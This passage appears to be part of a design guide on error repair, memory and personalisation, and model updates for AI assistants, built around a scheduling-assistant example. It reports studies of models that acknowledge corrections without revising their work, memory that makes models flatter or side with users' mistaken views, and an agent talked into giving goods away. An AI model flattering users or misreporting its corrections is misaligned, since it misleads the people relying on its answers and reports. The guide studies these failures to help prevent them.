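Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested more pointed questions. They had 214 people review an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest errors, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that prompt. However, its advantage was statistically clear only over the "what if" group, not over the group with no prompt. In an analysis that allowed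 for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no prompt. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is a poor basis for adding such questions to a product. Participants also rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their ratings would not have identified the better prompt.

If the scheduling assistant interrupts at all, it should ask about the specific uncertainty: "Dana mentions two days. Which one did she choose?" It can limit this question to messages that name more than one day, so that users don't learn to click through it without reading.

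A late correction is a sign that the user didn't notice the error in time. The team can record how long each wrong entry goes uncorrected and who reports it. The display works if users usually correct a wrong day before confirming the entry, rather than after Dana writes to ask about the Thursday invitation.

### Dismissing, correcting or taking over

Once the user has seen the mistake, they should be able to clear the entry with one tap (G8). Clearing it doesn't book the Friday meeting, so the user also needs a way to request that meeting, for instance by selecting "Friday at 3" in the email (G7). Google PAIR recommends asking for feedback when someone repeatedly rejects suggestions. A single dismissal could mean that the day was wrong, the meeting was unwanted or the user was busy.

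Correction (G9) can take several forms. *Direct editing* suits a user who knows the right value and can see the field that holds the wrong one. *Choosing among alternatives* is even quicker if the right one is listed, and the assistant could offer Friday because it has already found it in the message. *Rephrasing*, or telling the assistant in words what to do, is useful for requests too complicated for a field, such as "find a time when Dana and both Sams are free". With *manual fallback*, the user takes over.

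Google PAIR says that someone who takes over from an AI system needs to know the situation, what to do next and how to do it. The assistant should therefore open the calendar to Friday with the guest and title filled in and Dana's email shown alongside. An empty form would make the user repeat work that the assistant had done correctly.

The interface should make it easy for users to enter the right answer when they know it. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, repeated when asked again. Further asking had fixed only three by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat with the original question fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording, and still worked when the user sounded unsure.

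A vague challenge can make a model abandon a correct answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested models with follow-up messages that signalled a problem with their answer. When GPT had correctly handled a question that had no answer, it switched to an incorrect response in 10% to 14% of cases. A correction button labelled "Wrong day" that opens a list of days is therefore better than one labelled "Are you sure?"

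*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. The outcome was productive in 77% of cases where users corrected a factual error and 82% of those where they challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording the request was more likely than other responses to friction to end unproductively. These findings are correlations, and they rely on a model's judgement of which outcomes were productive. Users who can point out a factual error also already know something that users trying new wordings may not.

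### Who should do the repairing

Foosherian and co-workers found that users preferred to share the work of adapting after a breakdown. A better reason for sharing it is that when both sides have contributed to a misunderstanding, neither may have enough information to resolve it alone. In the Claude data, Shao and colleagues attribute 42% of friction to both sides together, typically because the user left something out and the model then misread the request. They attribute 39% to the model alone and 19% to the user alone.

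Even when a user and an AI system share responsibility for repairing misunderstandings, it may be unclear which of them should start. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a software agent, either through text or through a person who spoke its words. They started repairs less often over text than when a person spoke the words, and less often still when they knew the words came from software. An assistant that waits for users to point out misunderstandings may therefore leave some uncorrected.

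The assistant can start the repair by pointing out that Dana named two days, and the user can complete it by choosing one. But Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Aneja and co-workers in which requests for clarification made an agent seem less intelligent. That is a reason to ask rarely and specifically, though seeming slightly less intelligent is better than having a client arrive at an empty meeting room.

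### Corrections that do not last

Suppose an assistant schedules a meeting for Thursday and the user types "No, Friday." The assistant replies "You're right, I've changed it to Friday" and moves the calendar entry, but the invitation text still says Thursday. Language models often fail in this way over several turns. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) summarises research in which models performed 39% worse on average when a task unfolded over several turns, and struggled to recover even after users gave them the correct information.

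Part of the problem is that the rejected value stays in the conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) took tasks that ten models had solved and added a change of mind by the user. When the user considered an alternative and rejected it, that alternative appeared in 60% of the new errors. When the user replaced a requirement, the old requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors. Dana's sentence similarly has a cancelled day next to the new one.

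A model's acknowledgement of a correction is an unreliable sign of whether it has revised its work. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) measured the two separately. In coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work after only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised their work after 94.3%.

Users can try starting a new conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends first asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking that summary to the new conversation. This removes clutter, but the user should check the summary first because it may preserve the error. A restart also can't supply knowledge the model lacks, which is probably why a fresh chat fixed none of the 81 trivia answers.

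Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a more selective method called Loci. It treats the conversation as a series of stored interpretations and estimates which ones have ruled out what the user wants. Suppose the assistant has stored "Thursday" and "30 minutes". It trusts the day at 70%, since the message was long, and the length at 90%. The user rejects the proposal without giving a reason. If the only other possibilities are Friday and 60 minutes, three candidates remain:

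| What the user may want | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 30 minutes | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 73% |
| Thursday, 60 minutes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 19% |
| Friday, 60 minutes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 8% |

Each weight is the chance that the day is as stated multiplied by the chance that the length is as stated. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.37, gives the probabilities. The stored day is wrong in both Friday rows, so its probability of error is 81%. The stored length is wrong in both 60-minute rows, so its probability of error is 27%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the stored day and length may both be wrong.

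Loci then applies two thresholds, much as LookOut did. It keeps an interpretation that is probably right, deletes one that is almost certainly wrong, and asks the user about any in between. With thresholds of 20% and 90%, it would ask whether Thursday is right. If the user says no, the probability that the length is also wrong falls to 10%, so the assistant keeps the 30 minutes.

In conversations where errors arose naturally, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to recover than the best alternative, depending on the domain. The method assumes that users answer the checking question correctly. A good interface can often remove the need to search for the error, because a user who taps "Wrong day" has already located it.

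A calendar assistant is safest when it stores the day, time and guests in separate fields and generates a new invitation after each edit. Code can then search the new text for the old value, such as "Thursday". *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that editing stored notes worked better than retracting a claim in conversation, so anything the assistant saved for later needs its own correction. If the old value reappears, or users have to correct the same field twice, the correction has failed.

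### Understanding why it happened

Under G11, a system should make clear why it did what it did. An explanation should help the user judge whether an entry is right before accepting it and, after an error, know when the same thing might happen again. *Justified or Just Convincing?* distinguishes *verifiability*, which is how well an explanation helps users check the answer in hand, from *simulatability*, which is how well it helps them predict what the model would do with different input. Dana's full sentence helps the user check the entry, while "The assistant sometimes picks a cancelled day when a message names two" helps them predict similar errors.

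A record of what happened is a more dependable way to find out why the model chose Thursday than asking the model. The record can list the message the assistant read, the sentence from which it took the time and any setting that applied. If asked, the model will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part. Even the reasoning that a model writes before answering may not reflect how it reached the answer. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues also rated this reasoning, and summaries of it, as the least helpful for understanding how the model did so.

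Some errors, such as an awkward phrase in a draft reply, need little explanation. Explanations can also reveal too much. Google PAIR gives the example of an email service that explains why it missed each spam message. Spammers would learn from this how to avoid the filter.

A useful explanation tells the user what to do differently. Google PAIR contrasts the message "No playlists yet" with one that asks the listener to add three songs so that the app can create a playlist. The team can test an explanation by showing users a similar email and asking what the assistant will do with it. Users who expect trouble with every email from Dana, or with every Thursday, have misunderstood the explanation.

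### Apology, explanation and regret

An error can annoy users and make them less confident in the system. Zhu and colleagues recommend addressing both, based largely on a 2021 study by Kox and co-workers. In it, explanations helped restore people's reasoned judgement of the agent, expressions of regret helped repair their feelings towards it, and combining the two worked best. Zhu and colleagues also cite later work by Liu and Cao, which found that apologies from an AI agent could be more effective than apologies from a person when people attributed the failure to technical or outside causes. A person's apology was more effective when the failure appeared to be an internal or human error.

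These findings are about restoring trust, which is not always desirable. Suppose the assistant picks the right day in 97% of messages that name one day and 70% of those that name two. After the mistake with Dana, a warm apology may bring the user's trust back to its earlier level without making the assistant any more accurate, so the user would accept the next wrong day as readily as the last. Liu and Cao's finding adds to the problem because it gives companies a reason to blame outside causes, whether or not those causes were responsible.

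An apology may keep the user from abandoning an assistant that handles most messages well. It is also ordinary courtesy to acknowledge a mistake, particularly one that has embarrassed the user in front of a client. Neither reason requires a persuasive apology, so a brief "sorry" is enough. The explanation should warn the user about messages that mention two days. The assistant should promise improvement only if something has changed, such as a correction that it will learn from.

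The team should therefore judge the apology by what users do with the next few suggestions, not by how satisfied they are after it. If it worked, users will check the day more often when a message names two days and treat other suggestions as before. The apology has restored too much trust if users stop checking even when a message names two days, and too little if they stop using the assistant for simple requests.

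### One error message, rewritten

Suppose the user confirmed the Thursday entry, the assistant sent Dana an invitation, and the user has now tapped "Something is wrong". The messages below are invented replies to that tap.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Oops! Something went wrong." | "This meeting may be on the wrong day. Dana's message names two." |
| Evidence | None | "I can't do Thursday at 3 any more, so let's say Friday at 3." |
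| Current state | None | "Your calendar says Thursday at 3. Dana has an invitation for that time." |
| Next step | "OK" | "Change to Friday and send Dana an update" / "Choose another time" / "Edit it myself" |
| Apology | "We're so sorry! Our AI is always learning." | "Sorry about the mix-up." |
| Next time | None | "Check the day when a message names more than one." |

The new version uses "may be" because the user has not yet said what is wrong. It also includes the fact that Dana has the old time, which the user's own calendar would not show. The label on the first button lists both of the button's effects, so nobody sends a client a second email by accident. The team should keep the advice about checking the day until it has tested a fix on messages that name two days, even if the advice makes the assistant look less capable.

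## Memory, personalisation and reliance in long-term use

After the mix-up with Dana, the scheduling assistant may store the correction and apply it to later messages. Over several months it also collects meeting lengths, contacts and habits. Meanwhile, its user stops making some checks, such as rereading each email before accepting a booking. A stored fact can cause a mistake long after the conversation it came from, and a user who no longer checks is less likely to catch it.

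### How assistants remember

Chat assistants follow G12 (remember recent interactions) almost automatically because the model receives the whole current conversation each time it replies. A user can therefore say "Move it to Thursday" without explaining what "it" is. Memory across conversations needs extra steps. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three: the system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves some of them later, and inserts them into the prompt of a new conversation. Assistants keep four kinds of material, and each can fail in three ways. The examples are invented.

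| What the assistant keeps | Out of date | Wrong | In the wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts ("Works in Leeds") | The user has moved to York | Leeds was a colleague's office | It suggests Leeds cafés for a lunch on holiday |
| Passages from past conversations | It finds last year's travel plan | It finds a draft the user rejected | A search for "Sam" brings up the other Sam |
| A summary of many conversations | "Preparing a product launch", after the launch | "Changing jobs", when the user was only considering it | The job search appears in a note to the user's manager |
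| Inferred preferences ("Likes short meetings") | The preference dates from one busy month | Only one client wanted short meetings | It allows 15 minutes for a medical appointment |

OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to go stale. For example, a traveller who has returned home may still get restaurant suggestions for Singapore. In 2025 the company added a background process that builds memory from many past chats. A stronger version in 2026 also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% with the 2025 version to 75.1% with the 2026 version, so stale answers should be rarer but far from eliminated.

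Users seldom ask for the memories that an AI system stores about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed a message with a word such as "remember". A keyword search can miss indirect requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same split among 7,051 memory updates, with 95% automatic. G13 (learn from user behavior) recommends learning without being asked, so these figures alone are not evidence of bad design. The content of the memories is more troubling. In the donated data, 52% described the user's inner life, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and about 16% did not rest directly on what the user had said.

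### Seeing and deleting what is stored

G17 recommends global controls, and the large assistants now have many. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can correct, a list of sources that may appear under a personalised reply, and switches for different kinds of memory. Users can also mark a source as relevant or not relevant. This is a good example of granular feedback (G15) because users can report a bad memory separately from a bad answer. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, so notes from one piece of work are less likely to surface in another. Users can also pause its memory or permanently reset it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude saves sensitive topics only while a setting is on, shows a notice each time it does, and never stores some details,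 such as government identity numbers.

These controls help only if they cover what the system retains. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two users with 83 personal details each, mentioned the details in ordinary chats, and later asked about each one. They first deleted the chats but left saved memory in place. Then they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

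| | Details retained (of 83) | Details shown on the memory page | Answers revealing a detail, with saved memory | The same, after deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 10% | 1% |

Two of Replika's figures, 49 and 26%, are derived from the published averages. A user who reviewed ChatGPT's memory page would have seen about half of what the assistant could recall, and the pages for Copilot and Gemini showed nothing. OpenAI says that its summary may leave things out, but users can't correct entries that aren't displayed.

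The deletion results are less certain. In a second set of chats, which included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's rate after deletion was 2% instead of 24%, so one figure per product is only a rough guide. The wait after deletion may also have been too short, and some of the leaked details may have been awaiting removal. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread, and it allows up to 30 days to remove what it has derived from past chats when a user switches that feature off. Users who have just pressed "delete" would still expect the details to be gone, so the confirmation should state when the deletion takes effect.

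The wording of memory controls can easily mislead users about what the controls do, contrary to G16 (convey the consequences of user actions). In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but does not delete its source. Turning memory off leaves old chats in place, and the system may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copies in the summary, files and connected apps. A single "forget this" command that found all the copies and listed them before deleting them would follow G16 much better.

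### Three declined invitations

Suppose the user has declined three invitations to meetings at 9 in the morning, and the assistant infers that they avoid mornings. Whether this is reasonable depends on what else the assistant has seen. Assume that 20% of users avoid mornings and decline 90% of morning invitations, while everyone else declines 30%. After three separate refusals, the probability that this user avoids mornings is

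0.2 × 0.9³ / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.3³) = 87%

If all three refusals came in one week when the user was travelling, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability that the preference is real is only 43%. If the user also accepted two other morning meetings, it is 12%. An assistant that counts refusals and ignores acceptances will therefore learn preferences that do not exist.

If the evidence holds up, the assistant should store the observation separately from the conclusion:

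| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | Declined 9:00 work meetings on 3, 12 and 24 March |
| Inferred | May prefer work meetings after 11:00 (not confirmed) |
| Used for | The order of suggested times for work meetings |
| Review | After eight weeks, or when the user next accepts a morning meeting |

The entry gives no reason for the refusals. A reason such as "not a morning person" or "sleeps badly" would be a guess about the user's character or health, and it could surface in conversations unrelated to the calendar. The "used for" field prevents the assistant from applying the preference to medical appointments or declining a morning invitation on the user's behalf.

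When a scheduling assistant infers that a user prefers afternoon meetings, it should tell the user the first time this inference has an effect. Above the suggested times, it could display "Afternoon times first, because you declined three morning invitations", followed by the buttons "Keep doing this", "Only this month" and "Stop". The user's feedback then applies to the inference, not to the whole suggestion. A short note next to "Stop" can explain, "Morning times will appear again. Your existing meetings will not change." The user should also be able to edit the rule without deleting it, for example by changing its time from 11:00 to 10:00 or limiting it to Mondays.

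Deleting the inferred preference may not be enough, because the three refusals are still in the calendar. If the assistant analyses the calendar every night, it will infer the preference again by the next morning. It therefore has to record that it may not use those refusals again. This record is also a memory, so it belongs on the settings page, where the user can remove it. The page should also have a switch to stop all learning from behaviour and a separate control to delete everything learned so far, since a user may want one without the other.

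A preference can also become impossible to disprove. Once the assistant stops suggesting morning meetings, the user has none to accept, and their absence looks like confirmation. The assistant can avoid this by occasionally including a morning time among its suggestions. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Newman and co-workers in which people's behaviour often differed from the preferences they had stated at the start of a session, and drifted further from them over time. So even a preference that the user has confirmed needs an occasional check.

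### Memory and agreement with the user

Memory can change the advice a model gives, which is much harder for the user to notice than an error such as a wrong meeting time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, written from the viewpoint of the person whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as too agreeable if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chats, and with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from those chats.

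| | Too agreeable without background | Change with full chats (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable even after long, unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. The study measured what models wrote, so it doesn't show whether students would have acted on the advice. GPT 5.1's result suggests that developers can prevent the effect, at least for this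 kind of question.

To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked a related question that the model could answer correctly without any background. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 18% to 41% when it had a memory system's notes. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes.

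The notes were worse because extraction tended to keep what the user had claimed and drop the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the system with the highest rate, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral error (44%) or criticised it (42%). It fell to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake, because the admission was in the user's own words. Labelling the full conversation as "memories" also raised the rate of switching on moral questions, from 13% to 21%, although the text was the same. Replacing the conversation with extracted notes, without that label, raised it from 13% to 28%. Extraction had the larger effect, but fixing only the notes will leave part of the problem in place.

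Bensal and colleagues then tried three remedies on Mem0, where the rate on moral questions was 41%. The rate fell to 27% with a warning that memories may contain misconceptions, to 20% when the assistant's side of the conversation was included, and to 13% when a prose summary of both sides replaced the notes. The warning slightly lowered the system's score on a separate recall test, while the other two remedies raised it. Neither of those two is ready for use. Including the assistant's side sometimes led the system to record the assistant's correction as the user's own opinion, and the summaries had no way of resolving contradictions as they accumulated.

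The same influence can be useful. On moral questions, when the user's stored belief was correct, memory changed models' wrong answers to the right ones in 72% to 87% of cases. A system that ignored its notes would avoid the harm but also lose this benefit. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to let a memory guide its answer and when to suppress, update or limit that memory.

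It is difficult to filter out harmful memories without also losing helpful ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions with a list of memories in the prompt. The median model let an irrelevant memory distort its answer in 53% of cases and deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 97%. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for examples that provoke failure and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Their comparison of filters is more informative. Passing on only memories that closely resembled the question cut irrelevant intrusions from 50% to 0% and deference from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to use a helpful memory in 97% of the cases that called for one, up from 20%. When a separate model selected the memories, that failure rate was only 27%, but deference hardly fell, presumably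 because a user's opinion about a topic is relevant to a question about it.

Designers need to control what a memory may be used for, as well as check whether it is relevant. A memory that a user is vegetarian should shape restaurant suggestions, but a memory that the user believes their new manager is incompetent should not be used to decide who was right in a quarrel with that manager, however closely it matches the question.

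Agents can drift in the same way through their own accumulated context. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found gradual behavioural drift in 56 of 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, customers of an office vending business run by a Claude agent persuaded it over three weeks to give discounts and free goods, until it had set prices to zero and the business went broke. No single request would have looked alarming, but a team can catch this kind of drift by giving the agent the same test request every week, once with its accumulated memory and once without, and comparing the answers. The comparison also distinguishes drift from developer updates, such as the 2025 one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because an update affects both answers.

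### What users stop doing

A person who uses the assistant every day may lose *vigilance*, the habit of checking, or *skill*, the ability to do the task without help. Vigilance understandably fades when checking rarely turns up a mistake. If the assistant makes ten suggestions a week and 3% are wrong, someone who checks every one will find a mistake about once every three weeks. As the assistant improves, checking becomes less rewarding, and the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

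Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case from driving. A Tesla owner had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his final trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. The car then drove under a lorry trailer that was crossing the road. A calendar does not need the constant attention that driving does, but the same sequence of long success, less supervision and a rare failure can occur with any system that is usually right.

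Personalisation may make checking even harder. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Daronnat and co-workers, using a collaborative game, in which predictable errors did less harm than random ones because people could learn to compensate for them. For example, a user might learn to check the day whenever a message mentions two days. If the assistant's behaviour shifts with every new note in its memory, the user's knowledge of its weak points goes out of date. This favours a few stable, visible preferences over many small automatic ones.

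Emotional or practical dependence appeared in 54 of the 695 incidents. In 49 of them, the user took part in each step, and most of these involved someone confiding in or consulting a chatbot. In one, a 14-year-old boy used a Character.AI companion for ten months, grew isolated from family and friends, and died by suicide. A lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fuelled his attachment. In another, a Belgian man became dependent on a companion chatbot within six weeks and also died by suicide.

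Such cases are serious enough to justify precautions, but they can't show how common dependence is, because incident collections contain only what the press or the courts have noticed. They also can't separate cause from effect. People who are already lonely may turn to a companion more often, and heavy use may then make them lonelier. To distinguish the two, researchers need to follow people over time, ideally with some assigned at random to use less.

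A company can run a study of this kind on practical dependence with its own product. It could randomly assign new users either to work with the scheduling assistant for twelve weeks or to arrange meetings by hand. At the start and the end, both groups would schedule ten meetings unaided and review ten suggestions, three of which contain planted errors. If the assistant's users get worse at scheduling unaided compared with the other group, they have lost skill. If they still schedule well but miss more planted errors, they have lost vigilance, and better prompts to check suggestions may help. The team should count people who drop out, since those who stop using the assistant may differ from those who depend on it.

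Losing a skill matters when the person has to take over after a failure, has to judge the system's work, or values the skill for its own sake, as a student or a writer might. Not every loss matters, since few people would mind becoming slower at comparing four calendars by hand.

### Personalisation and independence

Zhu and colleagues' principles include adapting to the user's changing behaviour, remembering the user's goals and values, and preventing unhealthy dependency. They call the user's autonomy and competence a first-class constraint, which suggests that these should come first, but they don't say how much personalisation a designer should give up for them.

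One argument for personalisation is that it saves effort, since people do not want to explain their diet, camera or working hours in every conversation. Zhu and colleagues cite work by An and co-workers in which adapting an agent's replies to what it knew about the user reduced frustration and increased engagement. Another argument is based on respect for users. Adults who enjoy a companion that remembers them are entitled to choose one, and a designer who withholds memory for their own good is making a decision that belongs to them.

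Engagement, however, is an ambiguous measure because it rises both when a product is useful and when people can't stop using it. Users also can't easily consent to an effect they don't notice. Someone who asks for an honest opinion about a quarrel has not agreed to have the assistant take their side because of an old note in its memory. Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about flattery and found that they did little to reduce its influence, so telling users about the problem is not enough. Zhu and colleagues cite Prada and colleagues, who argue that making an agent as capable as possible can undermine people's own competence.

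The two aims conflict less when memory supports users' goals as well as their habits. An assistant that has learned only from behaviour will write more Spanish replies for a user who always accepts its drafts. If it also knows that the user is trying to learn Spanish, it can offer to correct the user's own draft instead. The assistant has to ask about such goals, because a goal that the user keeps failing to meet leaves little trace in their behaviour.

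Where a conflict remains, Zhu and colleagues cite a useful standard from Carli and co-workers: keep dependence caused by design to the minimum necessary. A team can apply it by switching off one personalised feature for a random group of users. If those users finish fewer tasks or make more mistakes, the feature helps them. If they do just as well but spend less time with the product, the team should probably remove the feature, even though engagement figures will fall.

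## Updating a system that people already use

The scheduling assistant also changes when its makers replace the model behind it, and this can affect every user at once. A user who has learned to check messages that mention two days may keep checking them after a new model reads them correctly, while accepting the new model's mistakes with recurring meetings. More wrong bookings then reach the calendar, even though the assistant has become more accurate.

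### Backward compatibility

Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They borrowed a term from software engineering, where a new version of a program is *backward compatible* if whatever relied on the old version still works. They defined an updated AI model's *compatibility score* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

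Suppose the old model reads 80 of 100 messages correctly and the new one reads 90, but 8 of the old successes break:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90. A user who knew exactly which kinds of message the old model got wrong would have checked those 20 and caught every mistake. After the update, the same user would check the same 20, find the 2 that are still wrong, and accept the 8 new errors without checking them. The new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but 8 wrong bookings would get through instead of none.

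A score of 0.90 is what one would expect if the new model's errors were unrelated to the old model's. The new model is right on 90% of the cases the old model got right and 90% of those it got wrong (18 of 20), so knowing where the old model failed no longer helps users predict where the new one will fail. A team should therefore compare the score with the new model's overall accuracy, because users' habits are still useful only if the score is clearly higher.

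Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an update on online workers, who could accept a simulated AI system's recommendation or do the task themselves. Partway through, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one. When the new system made errors in cases where workers had learned to trust the old one, the workers and the system together did worse than before. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a paper on medical AI, notes that such teams eventually recover as people learn the new system's weak points, but that patients could be harmed in the meantime. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper by Bansal's group, cites a real-world example from a news story about Tesla owners who were confused by software updates to their cars.

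A developer can train the new model to avoid breaking old successes. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on the cases that the old model got right)

If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, a common formula puts the loss at 0.92. With λ set to 1, the loss doubles to 1.83 if the old model got that case right and stays at 0.92 if the old model got it wrong. A larger λ preserves more of the old model's correct answers but leaves less room for improvement elsewhere. On data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and the penalty let the researchers choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

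A company that rents a language model can't change how the developer trains it, so the company can measure compatibility but has few ways to improve it. The compatibility score also counts a new error about a lunch as much as one about a client meeting. The team can correct this by weighting each test message by the stakes identified in its error audit.

### Regressions between language models

A *regression* is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence of regressions in language models by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

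Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all the test numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither seemed to be doing the mathematics. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test could not show that it had lost a capability. Similarly, much of the code generated by the June version failed a test of whether it would run because the model had added formatting marks around it. The reply was right about capability, but a company's program that ran that code directly would still have failed. Knowing that the model's ability is intact does little to help users who depend on a certain behaviour.

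More recent work has counted regressions case by case. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompt, asking them to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. The accuracies below are averages over two test collections, and the compatibility scores are estimated from the published figures.

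| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Grades that went from right to wrong | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

In the first row, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what its predecessor had got right, which is worse than the paper suggests. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades. But the older model was correct on 58% of grades, and 28% of that is only 16 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 21 points, so the 28.0% must be a share of all grades.

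Much of the damage from the update to GPT-5 Mini came from a mismatch between the new model and a prompt that had suited the old one. With a different prompt, which broke the relevance judgement into a list of questions, the same update raised accuracy from 39% to 45% on one collection and from 50% to 51% on the other. Yu and colleagues conclude that developers should retest their prompts after every model update. But the list of questions made some smaller updates less stable. In the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, 4.8% of grades regressed with the simple prompt and 11.5% with the list.

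A small change in average accuracy can hide large gains and losses on individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of models on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Over half the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change, but among the rest, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. It got worse at physics, and an update to the Qwen model got worse at law. A user who asks Llama mainly about physics would see accuracy fall after the update, even though the published average rose.

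For now, a team has to look for regressions before release, because there is no reliable way for the assistant to spot risky requests and send them to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested warning signs such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. The best sign depended on the task and on the pair of models. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model fixed some regressions but also lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming tasks. The study used small open models, and the method needs access to internal probabilities that many commercial products don't provide.

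### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

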